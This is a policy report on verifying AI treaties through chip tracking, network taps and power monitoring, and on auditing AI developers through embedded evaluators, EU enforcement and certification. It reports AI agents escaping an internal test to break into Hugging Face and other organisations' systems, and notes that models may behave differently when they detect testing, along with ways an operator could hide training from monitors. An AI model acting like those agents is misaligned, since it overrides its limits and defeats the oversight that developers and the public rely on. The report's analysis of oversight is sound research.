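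An operator can also hide work by overstating how long a declared job took. Suppose it writes deliberately slow code for a harmless job and declares that the job kept 1,000 chips busy for two weeks. It could then run a faster version in one week and use the chips for something else in the other. Re-running the declared job would not reveal this, because the calculation gives the right answer. Baker and colleagues therefore want a way to estimate how fast a job could run on given hardware and how much power it should draw, but how to do this is still an open research problem.

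### Watching the network and the power supply

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap, a device attached to the cables, could record this traffic and compare it with the declared work. The two sides would have to vet the device jointly, since each would suspect the other of adding a back door.

Inspectors could also watch power use and network activity from outside, without reading any code. Ansari reports that software trained on such signals recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. If the software is equally accurate at recognising other work, and a data centre runs 100 training jobs among 10,000 others, it would flag about 95 of the training jobs and 500 of the others. These flags would still help inspectors decide which logs to check. But nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises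 the work.

Limiting the connections between groups of chips would make large training runs difficult. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another and a very slow one to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space. But to join a larger training run, it would have to send out updates to the model's weights after each step. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 27 minutes to send at one gigabit a second, compared with a fraction of a millisecond for a page of text.

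This depends on training methods staying as they are. If a developer found a way to exchange updates only once every 500 steps, the same connection would add about three seconds a step, and the limit would do much less to prevent training.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually verify compliance through six largely independent "layers". They think each layer could be sufficient on its own if fully built.

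| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Insecure chips may need replacing, and suppliers may not be trustworthy |
| Network taps | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total use, and inspectors re-run some of the work | Needs trusted computers for the analysis |
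| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily verify the findings |

Several layers of verification together could detect violations much more reliably than any one alone. If six fully independent layers each had a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation, the probability that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95 percent.

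But the layers are less independent for a hidden site. Older chips in a secret building would have no protected records, and nobody would have installed taps or sensors there. Only the three layers that rely on people would remain, with a combined 78 percent chance of detection on the same assumptions. A government that frightens its staff into silence could weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The six layers are therefore likely to work best at declared data centres, where violations are already hardest to hide.

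Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the layers that use chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on staff need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

### Which tools exist

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The tools a treaty would need most, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, were the least mature. The table below combines his ratings with the other papers' assessments.

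| Tool | Stage | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Exists | The host must agree |
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Exists | Leaves out chips that a company owns and uses itself |
| Power monitoring | Exists | Can find large sites but not identify their work |
| Software that recognises training | Prototype | Untested against deliberate evasion |
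| Limits on outside connections | Proposal based on existing parts | Training methods that need less communication |
| Re-running work for a rival state | Proposal | Needs a computer that both sides trust |
| Network taps for treaty use | Proposal | Design, manufacture and joint vetting |
| Meters built into chips | Proposal | No working prototype |

The H100 already contains counters that track its operations. Ansari considers them weak evidence against a determined cheat because engineers designed them for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. A purpose-built meter would take a leading chip company 18 months to four years to develop, according to an estimate he cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, a treaty could rely on such meters between 2032 and 2034.

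Retrofitting existing chips could be faster. One design adds a secure processor next to the chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years.

Ansari thinks these devices need to show evidence of any tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, but don't have to be unbreakable. A broken device would then prompt a visit, if the treaty allowed inspectors to make one.

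### How well the nuclear comparison holds

AI chips resemble nuclear material in some ways that could help inspectors. Few companies can make advanced ones, much as few countries can enrich uranium, and the largest data centres are hard to conceal. Inspectors can also count chips, unlike plutonium in solution.

A few manufacturers dominate the industry now, but Ansari warns that this could end at about the time the treaty tools are ready. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200 chips because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Once China makes large numbers of advanced chips, inspectors will need access to its factories as well as to the sales records of Western companies.

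AI chips also have far more ordinary uses than highly enriched uranium. A country with 25,000 of them may be running a search engine, whereas 25 kg of highly enriched uranium would call for an explanation. Inspectors therefore can't treat possession of chips as a warning sign and have to examine how they are used, which exposes much more of the owner's business.

A data centre can also change what it runs in seconds, without moving anything. Nuclear work leaves particles that a laboratory may still find years later, and plutonium particles exposed North Korea's false declaration. A training run leaves no such traces once the operator deletes its logs. The finished model, the electricity bills and the staff's memories would still be evidence of a violation, but inspectors would need to know where to look for them.

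The greatest difference from nuclear inspections is that the amount worth detecting keeps shrinking. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, so the IAEA can plan around a fixed quantity, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take an eighth of that after three years, and 16 H100s could train it in 90 days. The treaty's members could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor far more chips and account for them more precisely.

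For this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research into better training methods. That rule would be harder to verify than any limit on chips, since a new method may fit on a few pages. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research, but these seem unlikely to expose a small group of loyal scientists working on a whiteboard.

### Secrets and small sites

Many governments and companies would object that inspectors could steal a model's weights, since a copy of the file works as well as the original. The usual reply is that a jointly vetted device could analyse the data inside the building and tell inspectors only whether the declared work matched the records, without showing them the data. Some Nvidia chips already have a mode that can run code both sides have approved while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that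 existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government, so this approach is better in principle than in practice.

Such devices also don't keep the locations of data centres secret. Coe and Vaynman argue that a good inspection may help an attacker, and this concern is fairly strong here because the draft treaty provides for disrupting dangerous AI projects if necessary. An attacker could use a complete list of a country's data centres to choose targets. Satellites already show the largest ones, so the list would reveal most about small or military sites.

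Another objection is that a cheat could split a training run among many small sites. The draft treaty would allow a group of 16 H100 chips to operate without monitoring. Twenty-five such groups would cost about $12.5 million in total and, if linked over the internet with no loss of speed, would complete a banned run in 29 days. In practice the links would slow the run, perhaps a great deal, but better methods are reducing the slowdown.

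The proposals would address this by tracking chips from the factory, so that it matters less which building they are in, and by limiting outside connections at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres, because groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could be combined for a large training run. Baker and colleagues accept that small-scale work will go unmonitored. The second approach is more practical while dangerous models need thousands of chips, but efficiency gains could eventually make it inadequate.

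A treaty could pass all these tests and still not make anyone safer. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors may confirm that a run stayed below a limit without knowing whether the limit was set at the right level.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Governments are far from agreeing to a treaty like this. The current AI talks between the US and China began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while the US at first issued no matching statement. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to amodo's newsletter post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

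When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that neither has any means of verification or enforcement. It compares them to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which helped the two sides avoid misunderstandings but did not limit their weapons.

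In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says that before the two countries could share reports of AI incidents, each would have to make its own AI companies report serious ones. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on, and find technical staff to do it. The governments' reports would be easier to check than a claim about a training run, at least when an AI agent breaks into a computer in the other country, because the victim has records too.

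The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should never launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this agreement. Xi's public position was more general. He said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

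TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be extremely hard because an inspector could watch an officer approve a simulated strike, and the army could remove that step from the software the same evening.

The two governments may make more progress on testing. Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. But Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Three days before the leaders met, the United States announced new limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, which China opposed. Trump has also said he rejects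 "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Researchers from the two countries are working together more closely than their governments. On 24 November, American, Chinese and other authors published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They start by turning broad aims into specific claims that someone could check, then distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they treat as complementary. The methods described above fit roughly into these categories. Inspectors and interviews provide oversight, a successful re-run is a kind of proof, and secure chips and network taps are infrastructure.

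The paper also considers how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They could try this without a treaty, for example by jointly testing a network tap on a small group of chips that neither uses for real work. Neither side would have to reveal a model or accept a limit, and each could have its best engineers try to fool the device.

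## Could inspections verify an AI developer's safety practices?

To verify an AI developer's safety practices, inspectors have to judge conduct inside the company, including how carefully it looked for dangers and what its managers did when they found one. A complete record of what every chip in a data centre computed would not show either. Inspectors can already check parts of this conduct, such as when a test took place and which model the staff tested. Checking that the tests were good enough is much harder, because there is no agreed standard.

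Inspectors counting chips can recognize a violation when a chip is missing from its rack, but two competent engineers can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model is safe to release. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively.

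A developer's declaration can be incomplete even if everyone who wrote it was honest, because developers may not know what their own systems have done. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models got into other organisations' systems. If each incident took place in a single run, an inspector who read 10,000 runs at random would have had only about a 20 percent chance of finding any of them.

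### From a promise to checkable claims

Suppose a developer promises: "We test models for dangerous capabilities before release." Nobody can check this as it stands, because almost any test would satisfy it. Following the approach of Shih and colleagues, an inspector could break it into narrower claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested every model it released | List of releases, matched with test reports | A new model may appear on the list as a minor update |
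| Testing ended before managers approved the release | Dated results and the dated approval | Managers may have had an hour to read the results |
| Tests covered hacking and biological weapons, with danger levels set in advance | Dated test plan and any later changes | The danger levels may be too lenient |
| Staff tested the same model that customers received | Digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and a repeat of some tests | The software around the model may have changed |
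| A bad result would have delayed the release | Minutes of past decisions and private interviews | Staff may be afraid to speak |

Checking the first two claims takes little more than the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors do. The last claim is about a situation that may never have arisen. The best evidence for it would be an earlier release that the company delayed after a bad result. Without one, the inspector has to rely on what staff say their managers would do.

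The test plan also has to specify how many times testers will try each task. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts. If testers try 50 times, there is a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) that they never see it succeed. With 150 attempts, that chance falls to about 5 percent. A team that made 50 attempts and a team that made 150 could both truthfully report that they had tested the model and found nothing.

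The Hugging Face incident could have happened even at a developer that had proved all five claims, because the agents escaped during an internal test and the promise covers only what happens before release to customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls for auditors to examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions.

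### What each kind of access can show

Outsiders could check a developer in four main ways:

| Access | What outsiders can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Dates, test plans and reported results | Anything the company didn't write down or hand over |
| Outside testing of a model | How the model responds to the tester's own tasks | How the company trained it, uses it internally and decides on release |
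| Evaluators inside the company | Training, internal records and decisions as staff make them | Records and people that the company keeps off limits |
| Certification of a country's oversight | Laws, regulators' staff and their record of enforcement | What a particular developer is doing |

Outside testing is the most direct of these, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test. Researchers have also found that models can behave differently when they detect a test.

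Brundage and his colleagues propose four "assurance levels" that describe how much an audit can establish. At the first level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and his colleagues say that neither the third level nor the fourth is feasible yet. If they are right, a clean audit today means roughly that the company's account is consistent, provided the company was honest with the auditors.

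### The EU's powers over foreign developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market, and fine its provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

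The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Commission can demand documents and can fine a company that withholds them or refuses access to its model. An American developer that wants to sell in Europe is in much the same position as an Indian drug factory that wants to sell in the United States. The rules give the EU little leverage over a developer that doesn't sell in Europe.

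Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales. A developer in a close race might rather pay that than delay a model by a month, but losing the European market would cost it far more.

The Commission has started with document review. It asked the largest developers how they had used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release. The Act requires both for very capable models. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although the companies must report such incidents. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what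 their agents were doing.

It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and lawyers disagree about how far it reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the European market (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). On that reading, the Commission could investigate an escape afterwards but could not inspect the test beforehand to see whether an escape was likely.

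In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources suggested that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

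### Voluntary checks in the United States

Checks on American developers have mostly been voluntary. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, the two governments' testing bodies, as voluntary. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which would give outsiders a right to check developers whether or not they agree to it.

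On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Independent evaluation is one of four measures in the one-page text, which does not set out how the reviews should work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a narrow contract with a friendly auditor.

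State governments have been less patient, and California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The court has not yet tested that claim. A lawsuit is a slow way to inspect a company, but a judge can order the company to hand over documents, which nobody can do under the accord.

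### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. Embedded evaluators, as the companies call them, could watch a model during training and talk to the people who decide on its release. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers.

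The two companies have kept their pledges to different degrees. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. OpenAI named four assessors a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe Apollo's terms.

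| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
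| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| If they disagree | METR can question a redaction publicly | Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The difference in access matters more than the difference in publication rights. An evaluator who can search internal records may find something nobody thought to mention, while one who sees only selected records depends on whoever selected them. Thezvi points out that OpenAI's four assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and will not check whether it follows its own safety commitments. METR is one of the four, but at OpenAI it will study only the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI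 acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.

Most of Anthropic's evaluators get much less access than METR, the only one in the highest of three tiers the company is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

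Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction is defensible, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But if an engineer says that a manager ignored a warning, no document records the conversation, and OpenAI declines to confirm the engineer's account, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined and that this limits its conclusions.

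Employees may not speak freely in interviews. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, their former colleagues have a reason to be careful. This makes interviews less useful for checking whether a bad result would have delayed a release, the claim that depends on them most.

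### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Auditors in Gujarat reported pollution far more honestly once factories no longer chose and paid them. AI developers still choose their evaluators, and some pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly for the work. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that an open letter from evaluators opposes significant commercial ties of this kind.

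Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, raises a similar question. It will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers. Thezvi relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it looks more like a contractor's work than an inspector's.

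Evaluators paid by someone other than the developer would still not be fully independent, because they need the developer to give them access. After the Hugging Face attack, researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. They later said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Their disclosure is probably the best evidence so far that a developer's control over access can soften a report even when the evaluators mean well.

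Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, weeks after promising them independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The terms improved within days, at least at Anthropic. That is encouraging, but a company could withdraw the better terms just as quickly.

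Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. OpenAI's protocols include these "cool off" periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. A stronger remedy would be to copy the Gujarat trial by having a regulator assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that developers share, and recheck some of their work.

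### Are there enough inspectors?

Very few companies need this kind of inspection. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects international rules to focus on five to ten of the largest. If ten companies each had six embedded evaluators, as Anthropic does, the system would need only 60 people at a time, far fewer than the FDA's drug inspectors.

Reading what the systems did takes a lot of labour. The METR and Redwood team had three people. OpenAI first gave them two days on site, which grew to six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions in the attack. At one minute each, reading them would take about 293 hours, while three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144. The investigators delegated much of their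 analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

Governments have some capacity of their own, but it is uneven. Britain gave the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. The US Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. Both funding figures are old, but they are small next to private spending. If Anthropic and Accenture spend what they expect to, their partnership will cost about $400 million a year, 40 times that American budget. The British institute has enough technical staff to test several models a year and to place a few people in companies, if the companies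 agree. The American body would have struggled to do both on its 2024 budget.

### Certifying the country instead of the company

A government could check whether another country's government properly supervises AI developers there, instead of inspecting those developers itself. Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues set out this approach, which they call jurisdictional certification, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They draw on international reviews of aviation, shipping and banking rules.

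States would set up an international organisation to agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. It would certify countries rather than companies, by examining whether their laws and regulators meet those standards. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to them. Companies in an uncertified country would lose customers and supplies, which would give them the same reason to press for reform as Mexico's airlines had.

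The main attraction is that foreign inspectors would never need to see a model's weights or training methods. The host government would handle those, and the organisation would check that the government had competent staff and used its powers. China or the United States might accept this even though it would refuse a visit from the other's engineers.

But the record of such reviews suggests that enforcement would be the weak point. Aviation auditors and reviewers of money-laundering rules both find that countries do much better at passing laws than at enforcing them. Governments would be more tempted to enforce weakly in AI, because they may see their leading developer as vital to their economy or army. A certifier would also have little to examine in a country that relied on a voluntary accord.

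The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can stop a drug from a banned factory but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a car part. In Belfield's version, an International AI Agency would monitor national rules, and countries without a certified system could not import advanced chips. Chips are easier to stop at a border, and many steps in their supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with six to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips less important. The threat would also have little effect on a country that made enough advanced chips of its own.

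### Trade secrets, box-ticking and fast change

Developers object that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The worry is reasonable, since a training method can be worth billions and an evaluator could remember it. Reuters reports that developers discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But evaluators may need information that a company considers secret to judge a risk, so a company that decides alone what is secret can hide a danger.

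Technology can solve part of the confidentiality problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute. It also quotes Google DeepMind researchers on another arrangement, in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This secrecy matters because a developer that knew the prompts could train its model to pass. These methods work for testing a model, but finding out why managers overruled their safety team requires people who can read internal records under a strict confidentiality agreement.

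Another objection is that companies would learn to satisfy the checklist without becoming safer. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common failures of certification: the organisation doesn't do what its certificate implies, or it does and the programme still misses its goal. Brundage and his colleagues would let auditors choose their own methods and would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects accounting firms. That should help with the first failure, though the dispute over the PCAOB's latest results shows that such a body needs protection from political pressure. The second failure is harder to fix while researchers don't know which tests predict harm.

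AI also changes so fast that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, which would lapse when any of those assumptions no longer held. For example, a finding about how a model responds to requests for help with hacking would expire when the company retrained the model. Automated checks would cover what changes daily, and human auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident.

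Cihon and colleagues suggest basing certification on longer-lasting features of a company, such as ethics training for its developers, and updating the technical requirements as the technology changes. But the longest-lasting requirements are often the easiest to meet on paper, since any company can send its engineers on a course. A better lasting requirement would be that someone outside the release team has the power to stop a release, because an inspector could ask when that person last used that power and read the records of what happened next.
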